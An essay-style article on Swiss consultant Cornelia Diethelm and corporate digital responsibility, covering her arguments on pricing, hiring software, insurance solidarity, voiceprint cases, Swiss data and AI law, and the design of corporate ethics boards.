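# Cornelia Diethelm and corporate digital responsibility in Swiss business

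## Where corporate digital responsibility came from, and how Diethelm came to it

Cornelia Diethelm is a Swiss consultant, lecturer and company director. In 2018 she founded the Centre for Digital Responsibility, a think tank for digital ethics that serves companies in German-speaking countries. Her central claim is that a company is responsible for what its data, algorithms and AI systems do to people, and that this responsibility goes beyond obeying the law. This idea is usually called corporate digital responsibility. Diethelm did not invent it, and in her early texts she mostly used the term "digital ethics".

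Diethelm (2019) states the claim most plainly in *Digital responsibility*, a short article for Swiss Post. She wrote that companies were in a gold rush over data and were promising customers lower costs and a better experience, but that "just because something is feasible does not mean it will also be accepted". Her main example is pricing. A shop can estimate what each customer can pay and charge one more than a neighbour for the same book. Diethelm called such prices unfair when the shop's only aim is to maximise profit. She thought it especially questionable for a shop to hide cheaper offers from well-off customers or overcharge someone in urgent need. She viewed a day pass that costs more in fine weather differently, because people can see the reason for the higher price.

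Acceptance is an odd test for an ethical claim, though a natural one to put to a business audience. Customers who do not know how a shop sets its prices cannot object to the method. Diethelm came close to granting this in an essay for Swico (2021), the trade association of the Swiss digital industry, where she wrote that a company's staff know far more than its customers do and that the gap widens with newer technology. The 2019 article also contains a stricter test, which is whether a use of technology conflicts with fairness, privacy or non-discrimination. The two tests give the same result in her examples, but they could differ, since most shoppers may be content with a discount scheme that treats a few of them badly.

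### What the term covers

Corporate digital responsibility is the idea that a company is responsible for the effects of its data and digital technology on people, society and the environment, beyond its legal duties. *Digital responsibility safeguards SMEs from reputational risks*, on the Swiss government's portal for small and medium-sized companies, kmu.admin.ch, follows this definition and describes compliance with data protection law as the start of prevention and corporate digital responsibility as the step beyond it. *Getting Started in Digital Responsibility*, from the business school IMD, uses the term more broadly. Its roadmap for companies, drawn up with the Swiss Digital Initiative, includes compliance in corporate digital responsibility, along with data privacy and risk management. The narrower usage has the advantage that a company can't take credit for obeying the law.

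A supermarket's loyalty card shows how corporate digital responsibility differs from related terms. The card links everything a customer buys to their name. Legal compliance requires the shop to tell customers what it collects and why, and to keep the data secure. If the shop has done both, it may well be lawful for it to search the records for customers who would pay full price anyway, so that it can stop sending them discounts.

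Digital ethics is the study of which uses of digital technology are right or wrong, including this one. Someone working on the question might weigh the shop's freedom to set its own prices against the interests of loyal customers who lose out without knowing it. That person need not work for the shop, and nobody has to follow their conclusion.

Corporate social responsibility is the older idea that companies are responsible for their effects on society. In principle this includes the effects of a retailer's loyalty card, but the standards behind the idea deal largely with matters such as labour rights and the conduct of multinational companies. A retailer can therefore have an excellent record with its cocoa suppliers without having considered the effects of its loyalty card.

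Corporate digital responsibility makes the ethical question a task for the company. Someone in the firm has to decide whether the discount analysis goes ahead, preferably by a rule the firm set beforehand, and be able to defend the result to customers. Corporate digital responsibility also covers the electricity the shop's servers use, since its definition includes the environment.

The term came into use in German-speaking Europe around the middle of the 2010s, and its meaning was still loose some years later. *Unternehmensverantwortung im digitalen Wandel* (2020), a collection published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung with the Wittenberg Centre for Global Ethics, contains 48 essays by 83 authors. Diethelm contributed one on ethics boards, committees that judge whether a company's data and AI projects fit its stated values. The introduction describes the concept as "relatively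 young", and contributors were free to define it as they liked. The name imitates corporate social responsibility, but according to the introduction, the two concepts otherwise had only limited similarities in theory and business practice.

In the foreword, Birgit Riess of the foundation and Martin von Broock of the Wittenberg Centre were more hopeful. They recalled that in the early 2000s it was also unclear what corporate social responsibility covered. A shared understanding formed later, around international texts such as the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights. They expected something similar to happen with corporate digital responsibility. Until then, a company that claimed to practise it could more or less choose its own standard.

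The closest thing to an official standard in the region comes from Germany, where the federal ministry for the environment and consumer protection ran the Corporate Digital Responsibility Initiative. The initiative set out nine guiding principles for companies, one of which is to put people at the centre when developing and using technical systems. In the foreword to *Corporate Digital Responsibility*, edited by Brink (2024), the ministry's state secretary Christiane Rohleder interpreted that principle as ruling out manipulative design, such as products that exploit human psychology to keep users online, and as including climate protection.

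### From Migros to a think tank of her own

Diethelm came to the subject from retail. She studied politics, business administration and economics at the University of Bern and later took two further master's degrees, in corporate communications and in digital business, according to *Machine* (2019), an interview page by the Swiss bank Vontobel. From 2010 to 2018 she was in charge of business ethics and issue management at Migros, one of Switzerland's largest retailers. Issue management means spotting public controversies before they damage the company. Her biographical note in the Swico volume emphasizes this skill and her ability to connect business with society's expectations. The test of acceptance plausibly comes from those years, since someone whose job is to know what customers will accept is likely to ask the same question about algorithms.

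Diethelm set up the Centre for Digital Responsibility in early 2018. The bank Vontobel called it the first Swiss think tank for digital ethics, a claim that is hard to check because it depends largely on what counts as a think tank. The Centre held its first conference, Shift, in 2019. By then she was also a course leader and lecturer at the HWZ, a university of applied sciences for business in Zurich.

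The Centre is a business, though "think tank" may suggest a charity or a university institute. Diethelm is paid to advise companies on the responsibility she argues they have. The Swico note calls the Centre independent, and also presents it as part of her work as owner of a company, Shifting Society AG. OnlineInfo.ch's *Shifting Society AG* (2026), which reproduces commercial register data, gives the company's purpose as providing services and trading in products for the digital transformation.

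She also sold them a monthly trend report on digital ethics, *Trendradar Digitale Ethik*, which the Centre published. *Digital ethics*, a 2019 article for charities in The Philanthropist, ended with an offer of a year's subscription for 3,900 Swiss francs. That price included a 40 percent reader discount, so the regular price was about 6,500 francs. The article also included advice that charities should invest in their own ethical compass and in their employees' knowledge.

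In 2021 Diethelm also co-owned Datenschutzpartner AG, whose registered purpose is legal services, especially in information technology and internet law. She was still on its board of directors in May 2026, according to register data in OnlineInfo.ch's *Datenschutzpartner AG* (2026). The data cover directors but not shareholders, so they do not show whether she has kept her stake. Datenschutzpartner can sell its services to firms that want to comply with the law, while her other company can sell to firms that want to go further.

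These interests are most relevant to her preference for voluntary rules. In Unic's *Digital ethics*, a text on a digital agency's website, Diethelm said that voluntary obligations take effect against unethical business practices much faster than the alternatives. She named ethics guidelines, well-trained employees and external ethics boards as means, all of which a consultant in this field can help to supply. Her argument may still be right, but her own support for it should carry less weight than evidence from people without a commercial interest.

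Independent voices on corporate digital responsibility are not so easy to find in a country as small as Switzerland. Vincent Kaufmann, who explains the subject on the government's portal for smaller companies, is the director of Ethos, a foundation of Swiss pension funds, and Diethelm has served on the Ethos board.

She still held most of her roles in 2026. HR Festival's *Cornelia Diethelm*, a speaker page for a March event, lists her as owner and managing director of Shifting Society AG, and the register data from May list her as chair of its board. In October, *Wo Responsible AI heute noch zu kurz greift* (2026), an interview in the Swiss IT magazine Netzwoche, introduced her as founder of the Centre for Digital Responsibility and lecturer at the HWZ.

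In that interview she said that before ChatGPT, people worried mainly about discrimination, manipulation and surveillance. Now they ask what will become of their jobs, whether they are handing their judgement over to a machine, and how to make AI agents safe. Her own position has changed less. She told Netzwoche that responsibility starts with deciding which problem an AI system is supposed to solve, and that AI cannot solve a shortage of resources in schools or hospitals, for instance. She also said that people remain responsible for the result and for any harm. She thought it had become more urgent for managers and employees to understand the basics of how AI works, because those who do not will trust its results too much or use it where it is unsuitable.

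### What Swiss law already requires

What companies can take on voluntarily depends on what the law already requires of them. For data, the main statute is the revised Federal Act on Data Protection, in force since September 2023. It applies to personal data whatever the technology, so it covers AI systems that process data about customers or staff. A company must tell people when it collects data about them and why. If a machine alone makes a decision that has legal consequences for someone or affects them considerably, the company must generally tell that person, who can ask for a human to review it. The company must also report serious data breaches to the federal data protection commissioner.

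WEKA Business Media's *Umgang mit Workation* (2025) explains that Article 8 requires both the company responsible for the data and any contractor that processes the data to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to protect it. The company must also make sure that its contractor does so. Since 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have also had to report cyberattacks to the authorities.

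For the supermarket with the loyalty card, this settles a good deal about how it collects and stores the data, but much less about the discount analysis. If the shop has told its customers that it uses their purchases for marketing, the main open question is whether withholding a discount affects someone "considerably", which a lawyer could argue either way. If it doesn't, the customer has no right to a human review, and the shop makes the decision on ethical or commercial grounds.

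As of December 2026, Switzerland has no general law on AI. In early 2025 the Federal Council, the Swiss government, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and incorporate it into Swiss law. On 28 October 2026 it took note of an interim report on the work. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, the general rules are to cover only areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. Any other legal changes are to be sector-specific as far as possible.

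The Federal Office of Justice is preparing the binding part, and the government plans to open the consultation on it in spring 2027. Cantons, parties and associations comment on the draft during the consultation, before parliament receives the bill, so binding rules will not come soon. Members of parliament have begun to prepare. In early October, Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reported that 30 members from both chambers had founded a group on AI.

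The government also wants guidelines and voluntary commitments to supplement the binding rules, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). The Federal Office of Communications has already published a guide to help associations and companies draw up AI codes. Swiss IT Magazine notes that such measures will not be binding. So for now, a Swiss company that wants rules for its AI beyond data protection law and its sector's regulations has to write them itself.

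## The case for going beyond the law, 2019 to 2020

Diethelm argued in three texts from 2019 and January 2020 that companies should do more than the law requires. The longest, *Digitale Ethik* (Diethelm and Sennhauser, 2019), is a 26-page white paper for the HWZ. Diethelm and Sennhauser did not mark who wrote which part, so its arguments should be attributed to both. Diethelm wrote the Swiss Post article of June 2019 alone. In the Unic interview of January 2020, only the answers are hers, and the interviewer, Philippe Surber, wrote the long introduction.

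The white paper goes well beyond business. It opens with a computer-generated portrait that sold at Christie's for 432,500 dollars, and it also discusses sex robots and autonomous weapons. Diethelm and Sennhauser predicted in passing that upheavals like those in *Terminator* and *The Matrix* were several decades away, but their case to companies depends little on that forecast. They were mainly concerned with things firms could already do in 2019, such as using software to set prices or screen applicants.

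### The argument

Diethelm's argument starts from the idea that people choose what technology is for. "Technology is never used in a neutral way", she wrote for Swiss Post, because someone always decides which data go into it and what purpose it serves. On this view, a company can't blame the algorithm. The argument fits machine learning slightly less well, because the software works out its own criteria from the data and, as conceded in the white paper, nobody may be able to trace them afterwards. But the company still chooses the data, the purpose and whether to use the result.

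A practice can be feasible and even lawful but still unacceptable. The white paper's example is the traffic display in Google Maps, which works because drivers share their location more or less voluntarily. One person accepts this as long as the data are secure, while another feels watched. To guide such judgements, Diethelm and Sennhauser borrowed eight values from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, including privacy, non-discrimination, solidarity and transparency. They did not rank the values, and thought society would have to debate each use of technology separately. That is reasonable, but it gives little help to a manager who has to decide quickly.

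Customers also know far less than the firm. The two authors wrote that companies inform people as the law requires, but that this does not work in everyday life because people click away privacy notices without reading them. Public bodies can leave people just as uninformed. In the Swedish town of Trelleborg, an algorithm had decided since 2017 who received welfare payments, and according to the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, residents did not know this.

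This step gives the strongest support for going beyond the law, because a company cannot treat uninformed customers' silence as approval and has to ask itself whether a practice is fair. The authors weakened the point by also telling individuals that they cannot delegate the responsibility to read privacy notices. It is hard to hold people responsible for reading notices that the authors themselves say do not work.

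The last step is about trust. Diethelm told Unic that trust forms the basis for innovations built on new technology, so a company that loses it will find its new products harder to introduce. Surber also quotes her from the newspaper Handelszeitung, saying that a focus on the customer when using data "builds trust and increases the acceptance of digital innovations". While the earlier steps concern what a company owes people, this one is a prediction about what will happen to its business. It is in tension with the step before it, because customers have no reason to trust a firm less until they find out what it is doing.

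### When a price difference is fair

Pricing is the most detailed example in the texts. Individual prices vary with the buyer, while dynamic prices vary with the time of purchase. In the white paper's example of an individual price, an airline quotes a customer more than the usual fare because its system has detected an expensive computer and recent visits to luxury hotel websites. Its example of a dynamic price is a strawberry slice that, on the day it expires, costs half as much at six in the evening as it did at noon. Diethelm and Sennhauser wrote that nobody minds this because the discount prevents food waste. They cited an HWZ study which found that customers would accept dynamic prices if they could see how the prices were set.

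The airline and the cake differ in several ways, so it is not obvious which difference matters. The authors stressed freedom of choice: shoppers can decide whether to buy the cheap cake, and travellers can avoid the rush hour. But someone who starts work at eight cannot take the ten o'clock train. The profit motive doesn't clearly separate the cases either, since an airline also sells cheap off-peak seats to make money. The remaining difference is whether the reason for the price is visible, as it is with Diethelm's fine-weather day pass. This would also explain why few people object to student discounts, even though they depend on who is buying. Tourists in the souk of Marrakech, another of the white paper's examples, know that traders judge them by their clothes and language, and they can haggle.

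Diethelm objected to purely profit-driven individual prices because they come at the customers' expense. That is true in some cases but not others. In an invented example where it is true, a bookshop pays 10 francs a copy and has two customers, one willing to pay 40 francs and the other 30. With a single price, the shop does best at 30 francs, selling two copies for a profit of 40 francs. If it can charge each customer their limit, it makes 50 francs, and the first customer pays the extra 10.

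Suppose instead that the second customer will pay only 20 francs. The best single price is then 40 francs, and the second customer does not buy the book. With individual prices, the second customer can buy it and the first pays no more than before. Diethelm's objection fits the first example, while economists who defend individual prices usually have the second in mind. Customers cannot tell which situation they are in unless the shop explains its prices. Diethelm advised companies to use new pricing models proportionately, rather than ruling them out, so as not to put good customer relations at risk.

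### Hiring by software, voice and face

According to the white paper, Amazon had to stop a program meant to assess job applicants automatically. The company had fed it data on several hundred thousand employees, a minority of them women, and the program treated female attributes as a disadvantage. A program that looks for what past employees had in common will mark down applicants who differ from them, even if no one writes a rule against women. Writing for Swiss Post, Diethelm made the stronger claim that Amazon had to admit its selection process discriminated against women. The white paper leaves open whether the software ever rejected anyone.

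The Amazon case is weaker than it looks as an argument for going beyond the law, because many countries already forbid employers to discriminate against women. It is better evidence that a company can unknowingly break a rule it accepts. Diethelm proposed internal guidelines and quality criteria, while the white paper mentions new approaches that require AI to document how it reached each decision. It also acknowledges that software can help applicants by comparing them on the same criteria and keeping a recruiter's personal preferences out of the decision.

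Voice analysis can extract thousands of features from a few spoken words, Diethelm and Sennhauser wrote, and experts can reportedly detect heart problems, Parkinson's disease and depression from them. An employer who ran such software on a job interview could learn things that a recruiter would not dare to ask about. If the software is wrong, the employer may reject someone for an illness they do not have. In her Swiss Post article, Diethelm asked whether it is wise to analyse applicants' voices or faces even when a company complies with data protection law, but she did not answer the question there.

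Asking applicants for permission does not solve the problem, since they may fear that they will not get the job if they refuse. At Diethelm's Shift conference in 2023, Laetitia Rameler presented a study on voice, speech and face recognition for TA-SWISS, a Swiss body that assesses new technologies. She raised the question of whether people feel free to refuse when the other side has more power, according to SocietyByte's conference report, *Digital & AI Literacy as a Pillar of Digital Responsibility*.

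### Insurance and solidarity

One worry about hiring software is that it misjudges people, but in insurance the worry is that its predictions could be accurate. People pool their money because they do not know who will suffer misfortune, and Diethelm and Sennhauser asked whether they would still do so if someone could calculate it.

Suppose that 1,000 people buy insurance and that ten of them will each lose 50,000 francs. If everyone shares the total loss of 500,000 francs equally, each person pays 500 francs, leaving aside the insurer's costs. If the insurer can predict exactly who the ten are, the other 990 have nothing to insure, and each of the ten faces a bill of 50,000 francs. Real predictions would fall somewhere in between. If the data narrow the ten down to a group of 100, that group shares the same 500,000 francs at 5,000 francs each, and the remaining 900 people pay nothing.

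The white paper applies this to car insurance. Even if the data show that women drive more safely than men, it objects to charging men more, because this would discriminate against men who drive well and undermine solidarity. If the insurer can measure each driver separately, a careful man gets the low premium he deserves, which removes the first objection, but the pool breaks up even further. According to the white paper, the European Court of Justice banned different liability premiums for men and women because they work against solidarity. Such a ban could just as naturally rest on equal treatment of the sexes, which would not stop an insurer from pricing each driver individually.

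The authors imagined health insurance premiums with bonuses and penalties for diet or gym visits, and thought that at some point one might as well abolish health insurance. But people can partly control their diet and exercise. A driver who pays less for braking gently may brake more gently, and then there may be eight losses to share instead of ten. The case for solidarity is much stronger for an inherited disease, where a higher premium cannot change anyone's behaviour.

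### Does trust pay?

One figure in the white paper fits poorly with the claim about trust. The bank PostFinance and the telecoms company Swisscom recorded customer service calls and turned each recording into a voiceprint, a code that identifies a person by their voice. Callers could opt out, but only 8 percent did. Diethelm and Sennhauser were plainly surprised that so few people were wary, given what a voice can reveal.

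Most callers may have liked the system, or they may not have known about it. Swisscom (2016) introduced it as a faster and more secure identity check, and PostFinance said in a press release that a large proportion of its customers appreciate not having to answer a string of questions. But when the jury for the *Big Brother Award in der Kategorie Publikum* (Big Brother Awards Schweiz, 2019), a negative prize for misuse of data, rang PostFinance, the announcement said the call was being recorded for quality and evidence. A fuller announcement that later featured in court did mention the voiceprint and invited callers to object. An opt-out system can't distinguish callers who agree from those who aren't listening. PostFinance now asks for a spoken "yes", and the share of callers who say it would be a better measure than the 8 percent.

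Research on manipulative web design raises the same difficulty. Dark patterns, as these designs are also known, get people to buy or sign up for things they did not intend to. At the 2023 Shift conference, Markus Zimmer of the ZHAW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, described a study in which people noticed the tricks but were just as willing to buy from the company and recommend it. SocietyByte reports that they had apparently resigned themselves to manipulation, the younger ones because they lacked motivation and the older ones because they lacked skills. The study measured intentions, which are weaker evidence than actual purchases.

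Habit may also play a part. For *Dark Patterns*, a master's thesis at the ZHAW, Mörgeli (2022) showed some participants a manipulative cookie notice and others a neutral one. Of those who saw the neutral notice, 82.1 percent accepted the cookies. The acceptance rate was somewhat higher for the manipulative notice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mörgeli suspected that people have become so used to these notices that they accept them whatever they look like.

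Other experiments suggest that manipulation can be profitable, at least in the short run. *SusBench* (2025), a paper on how AI agents cope with dark patterns, summarizes two of these experiments. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that dark patterns made people substantially more likely to sign up for services they did not want, and Koh and Seah found that countdown timers and low-stock warnings increased purchases.

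Diethelm is probably right that companies lose trust once people see their bad practices. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) describes a study in which participants were shown manipulative designs for car screens. Of 98 respondents, 81.6 percent said they would read consent screens more carefully in future, and most of this group trusted carmakers less than before. Yet the researchers concluded that recognising manipulation does not by itself lead people to protect themselves. There is also much less evidence that losing trust costs companies money.

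Her defenders can reply that all this shows resignation or ignorance rather than consent. That is a good reply, and it fits her point that customers know less than the firm. But it supports the ethical argument while weakening the commercial one, since resigned customers still pay. A company whose customers find it hard to leave, or never learn what it does, would need a reason other than profit to behave well.

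### Voluntary rules and the state

If customers rarely punish a company, the pressure has to come from somewhere else. Diethelm looked to voluntary commitments, which she told Unic were faster than regulation and, in many areas, much more efficient. She also warned of ethics washing, where a company publishes ethical principles to improve its reputation without changing what it does. She said this destroys trust and naturally leads to regulation. The warning makes more sense for an industry as a whole than for a single firm, because the firm keeps the full benefit of its own empty promises, while any new law applies to its competitors too.

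The white paper gives the state a larger role. It calls for cautious regulation that does not stifle useful innovation, but says the market alone cannot solve every problem. It proposes a federal commission on digital ethics to advise the government and follow developments in the EU. It also recommends a stronger data protection commissioner and public money for independent civil society groups, so that non-commercial interests get a proper hearing. The proposals have no obvious financial benefit for a consultant, which counts in their favour.

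Insurance is a good example of a problem that voluntary restraint cannot solve, though the authors did not spell this out. If one insurer goes on charging all 1,000 people 500 francs out of solidarity, while a rival uses the data to offer the 900 safe ones a policy for 50, most of the 900 will leave. The first insurer will then have to charge the remaining 100 about ten times as much or go out of business. The pool can stay together only if a rule binds both insurers.

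The voiceprints allow a rough test of the claim that voluntary commitments act faster. Swisscom dropped the system in April 2019, less than three years after introducing it, although data protection law would probably have allowed it to continue. PostFinance kept using voiceprints. It already asked foreign customers for consent because foreign law required it, so it knew how to do the same for Swiss customers. But according to FDPIC's *Postfinance* (2019), a notice from the federal data protection commissioner, the bank replied to an enquiry that June that aligning Swiss rules with foreign ones was a matter for parliament. Diethelm was arguing against this attitude, and Swiss Post, which owns PostFinance, published her article the same month.

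Parliament did change the law, and in May 2025 the commissioner ordered PostFinance to obtain express consent and delete the voiceprints of anyone who had not given it (FDPIC, 2025). PostFinance appealed, maintaining that its procedure was lawful. It said it had already planned to introduce the spoken "yes" in early 2026, which it then did. On 13 October 2026 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the bank. According to Inside IT's *Postfinance braucht Zustimmung für Stimmabdrücke* (2026), the judges held that a caller who keeps talking after the announcement has not given express consent, and that savings of 720,000 francs did not justify the practice. PostFinance has until 15 February 2027 to get consent for its old voiceprints or delete them.

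The law therefore took more than seven years to achieve what Swisscom did in the spring of 2019, which supports Diethelm's point about speed. But the law also applied to a company that had refused to change voluntarily. A third case, Migros Bank, is less clear. The bank, which belongs to Diethelm's former employer, planned to make its own voice recognition opt-in because it considered openness decisive (Migros Bank, 2025). Its slides date from November 2025, six months after the order against PostFinance, so it may just have been following the law.

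## Steps for companies and the case for ethics boards, 2019 to 2021

On the last page of their white paper, Diethelm and Sennhauser listed five steps for companies:

1. Write a data strategy with principles that state what the company does with data and what it deliberately does not do.
2. Consult an independent ethics board on larger projects and current cases.
3. Make someone in the company responsible for digital ethics, or create a new post.
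4. Train staff in the most relevant aspects of digital ethics.
5. Have independent outsiders test whether customers accept a digital innovation.

They gave each step a single line and did not say who decides when people disagree. Diethelm supplied some of the missing detail in January 2020, when she told Unic that companies should issue ethics guidelines and back them with "swift governance". Presumably she meant that a team with a doubtful project should get an answer quickly. She also asked for credible decision-makers and a culture in which staff can discuss sensitive topics openly.

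A small firm may struggle to pay for a board and outside testers. In 2022, IMD and the Swiss Digital Initiative published the Corporate Digital Responsibility Starter Kit. *Launch of the SDI and IMD Corporate Digital Responsibility Starter Kit* (Zahn, 2022) describes the kit as free, suitable for organisations of any size and requiring little money or staff time. IMD's Michael Wade advised that "the key is to just get started". The kit draws on interviews with Deutsche Telekom, Mobiliar, Merck, Swiss Re, UBS and Weleda, so the claim that it suits every size rests mostly on the experience of large companies. The white paper is more demanding because two of its five steps involve outsiders who may give an unwelcome answer.

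### Voice analysis in five steps

An invented case shows how the steps might work. An insurer has 1,000 applicants for its call centre and wants to buy software that rates their voices. Such software may pick up signs of illness, but the insurer's lawyers think the purchase is legal.

The first step is the data strategy, which is much more useful when it names specific practices. If it rules out drawing conclusions about health or character from an applicant's voice, the project ends there, before the company has spent much on it. If it only commits the company to treating applicants fairly, the head of recruitment can reply that the software treats everyone alike, and the project goes ahead.

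Next, the ethics board would ask what the software measures and what evidence links those measurements to good work on the phone. It might suggest a narrower use, such as transcribing the interviews. An independent board can say no more easily because it doesn't have to fill the vacancies.

The person responsible would check what changes when the supplier updates the software and answer applicants who ask why the company turned them down. The head of recruitment should not have this role, because he or she benefits from faster hiring.

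Training would have to cover the arithmetic of false positives. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants have depression, and the software detects it in 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 20 percent of the others. It will flag 40 people who are ill and 190 who are not. A recruiter who treats the flag as a diagnosis will be wrong more than four times out of five.

The acceptance test fits this case badly because the software affects applicants, while the white paper refers to customers. The insurer's customers may not care how it hires. The testers would have to question applicants, including rejected ones, and promise them anonymity, because someone who wants a job is unlikely to complain to the employer. They would also have to explain what the software can infer, or they would mistake ignorance for approval. It would make sense to run the test before the insurer pays for the software, although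 it comes last on the list.

Only the first step can stop the project by itself. The others work only if someone with authority acts on the answer.

### Who starts an ethics board

Diethelm's essay on ethics boards is her fullest treatment of any of the five steps. It appeared in the Bertelsmann Stiftung volume in 2020 and, in a shorter version, in the Swico report of 2021. She drew partly on conversations with the people in charge of such boards.

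Diethelm noticed that the initiative for ethics boards comes from people in newer units such as compliance, data protection, data management and innovation, rather than from corporate social responsibility departments. These people understand the technology and deal with data-based business models every day. They often face a conflict inside the company. Marketing managers want to know as much as possible about customers, while the data protection officer worries about the company's reputation and the head of communications wants to present it as responsible. According to Diethelm, this conflict often prompts the recommendation to set up a board. Most of the boards she describes are internal, partly because their founders were trying to solve an internal problem.

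Above all, staff want the board to settle open questions quickly and systematically. Its members therefore need the respect of their colleagues and the trust of the management. Companies also appoint several people who deal directly with customers, and they involve the corporate social responsibility department so that the board's judgements fit the company's other commitments. If a company has promised responsible marketing, for example, the board should keep dark patterns off the company's website. Staff also hope the board will give them a protected setting to think through the consequences of their work and knowledge they can share with others.

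Diethelm called it a mistake to copy another company's committees, because a board has to suit the firm's culture and people. This is sensible advice, but if every company designs its own board, outsiders will find it hard to compare them, and a company that prefers a weak board can say that a weak one suits its culture.

### What the boards can decide

Of the companies in the essay, Swisscom has the most formal procedure. In 2019 it drew up six values, including transparency, customers' control over their own data and benefit to customers. Its Data Ethics Board examines projects that raise ethical doubts. At a hearing, the project team bears the burden of showing how it has applied the values. The board then withdraws to vote and immediately announces its recommendation, which sometimes includes specific changes. Every member must vote, and the company does not disclose individual votes.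 If the team refuses to follow the recommendation, the executive management decides.

The insurer Mobiliar also set up its Data Board in 2019, but relies on persuasion. The 13 members come from the business side and from fields such as data analysis, data protection and cybersecurity. They define the company's data ethics principles and advise project teams, mostly through personal contact, which Diethelm thought suited Mobiliar's decentralised culture. The company also hopes this will set it apart from its competitors. Diethelm mentions no procedure for teams that ignore the advice.

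At Avanade, a joint venture of Microsoft and Accenture, a task force puts the ethics guideline into practice and trains staff. The chief executive chairs a ten-person Ethics and Compliance Council, which presumably gives its decisions weight, though Diethelm does not say what it may decide. The software company SAP has had an internal ethics council since 2018, which wrote the company's principles for AI and advises development teams. An external panel at SAP discusses the opportunities and dangers of AI but does not judge individual projects.

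Novartis is the exception in the longer essay. Since 2017 the drug company has consulted an external committee, a network of more than 30 members that organises itself through a foundation. The committee first advised on whether a particular patient should receive a drug shortly before its approval, which doctors request when they see no other treatment. Novartis uses the committee's view as a second opinion, so here too the company makes the final decision.

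As Diethelm describes them, none of the boards can stop a project that management wants. Swisscom's comes closest, because a team can't quietly ignore it.

### Internal or external

The white paper recommends an independent board, but the boards at Swisscom and Mobiliar are internal. Diethelm wrote that members of an internal board inevitably take their cue from the most senior person and avoid opinions that could harm their careers. People responsible for revenue also have more influence than those in advisory units. By this reasoning, having the chief executive as chair weakens Avanade's council. Swisscom's voting rules give junior members some protection, although colleagues who have just debated a project can often guess how the others voted.

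Diethelm gave two further reasons for external boards. She said that outsiders know methods for analysing complex technical questions, and that the public finds them more credible than a company that judges itself. She expected more firms to appoint such boards in the following years. Despite these arguments, she recommended an internal board, ideally with an external one alongside it. The Swico version leaves out Novartis and all three reasons, and has only one sentence on external boards. Its readers in the Swiss digital industry therefore got the case for an ethics board without the main objection to internal boards, which are the usual kind.

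External boards also have problems. They depend on the company for information, and those at SAP and Microsoft do not deal with individual projects, where a company's principles are most likely to cost it money. The Novartis committee judges individual cases, but it started with an unusually narrow question about one drug and one patient.

Other contributors to the Bertelsmann Stiftung volume doubted that companies needed new bodies. Angelika Pauer, Ann-Sophie Stoppelkamp and Saskia Becke, consultants at PwC, advised companies to extend existing roles, especially those of the supervisory board and the chief digital officer. They argued that new posts alone can't change a company's culture. Extending existing roles would avoid creating a board that nobody listens to, but it would also leave ethical questions to the person responsible for making the digital strategy succeed.

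### The evidence that boards pay off

Diethelm's evidence for commercial benefits comes mainly from Avanade. The company's Swiss branch reported that its work on digital ethics had made staff more committed, and that it had turned down questionable orders and was winning new customers. The longer essay includes an estimate of five to ten percent additional revenue in Switzerland for 2018, which the shorter version omits.

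Avanade was promoting itself as a leader in digital ethics at the time, so it had an interest in reporting success. Diethelm does not explain how the additional revenue was separated from business the company would have won anyway. The refused orders are more persuasive, because refusing work costs money, but she does not say how many there were or what they involved. Avanade also sells to other companies, which can question a supplier before they sign a contract, so its experience is weak evidence about a retailer whose customers do not know what happens to their data.

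Her second example is weaker still. After long negotiations, Google, Apple and Microsoft agreed to comply with Swiss data protection law when schools use their products. Diethelm took this as a sign that technology companies can win over business customers through ethical behaviour, but the companies had only agreed to obey the law, and did so only under pressure from a large customer.

Diethelm named no project that the boards at Swisscom or Mobiliar had changed or stopped. Swisscom's withdrawal of its voiceprints in 2019 would be an obvious candidate, but she did not connect it with the board. She found that most companies said little or nothing about their boards because they wanted to gain experience first. She thought this was understandable, but said more openness could restore lost trust in business.

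### What principles leave open

Robert Ranisch and Lisa Schöttl, two ethicists writing in the Bertelsmann Stiftung volume, thought companies were competing to publish the finest principles while little changed in practice. They cited a study by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena that counted 84 sets of AI guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, but solidarity, one of the white paper's eight values, appeared in only six.

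Their main objection is that a principle can't determine whether a particular case falls under it, or what to do when it conflicts with another principle. A further rule could settle that, but someone would then have to interpret that rule, and so on without end, so at some point a person has to use judgement. In the invented case of the insurer, "fairness" could mean giving every applicant the same test or protecting those whose illness the test might reveal.

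Ranisch and Schöttl recommended that companies learn from medicine. Medical ethics uses just four widely accepted principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. It also has trained professionals, ethics committees in hospitals and independent review of research. The head of a clinical study does not carry out its ethical review, and they wanted companies to separate the roles likewise. Medicine has the advantage of a shared aim, the patient's welfare, whereas a company also has to earn money from the customers it is supposed to protect.

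Pauer and her colleagues cite a survey by their own firm, PwC, that points to the same gap. More than 60 percent of the companies surveyed had guidelines on digital ethics, but only a little over a quarter considered ethics when setting their overall direction. PwC sells advice on closing that gap, which is a reason for some caution about the figures.

Diethelm proposed countering ethics washing by combining guidelines with quick decisions, credible people and training. Swisscom's hearing addresses much of the objection because a team must defend a particular project before people who have to reach a judgement, but it does not meet the demand for independence. As long as a company keeps the results to itself, the public can't tell whether its board is strict or just for show.

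### Practice by 2026

The complaint about principles was still current six years later, when Kugler (2026) wrote in *Wie Schweizer Firmen KI verantwortungsbewusst einsetzen*, a column for the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, that frameworks for responsible AI show companies what to achieve but not how. For example, someone who has to introduce a "transparent" system does not know whether it must explain every decision, or to whom. Kugler described how four companies had dealt with such questions. The companies had presented their cases at a June 2025 event that the academy helped to organise.

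The fashion company Walbusch tells customers when software has answered their email, and asks them to reply if it made a mistake. BSI, which develops software for banks and insurers, highlights AI-generated passages in draft replies so that staff check them more carefully. The digital agency Liip evaluates the answers of a chatbot it built for the city of Zurich. In one test, the chatbot scored 73 percent for factual correctness and 84 percent for keeping to the information it had received.

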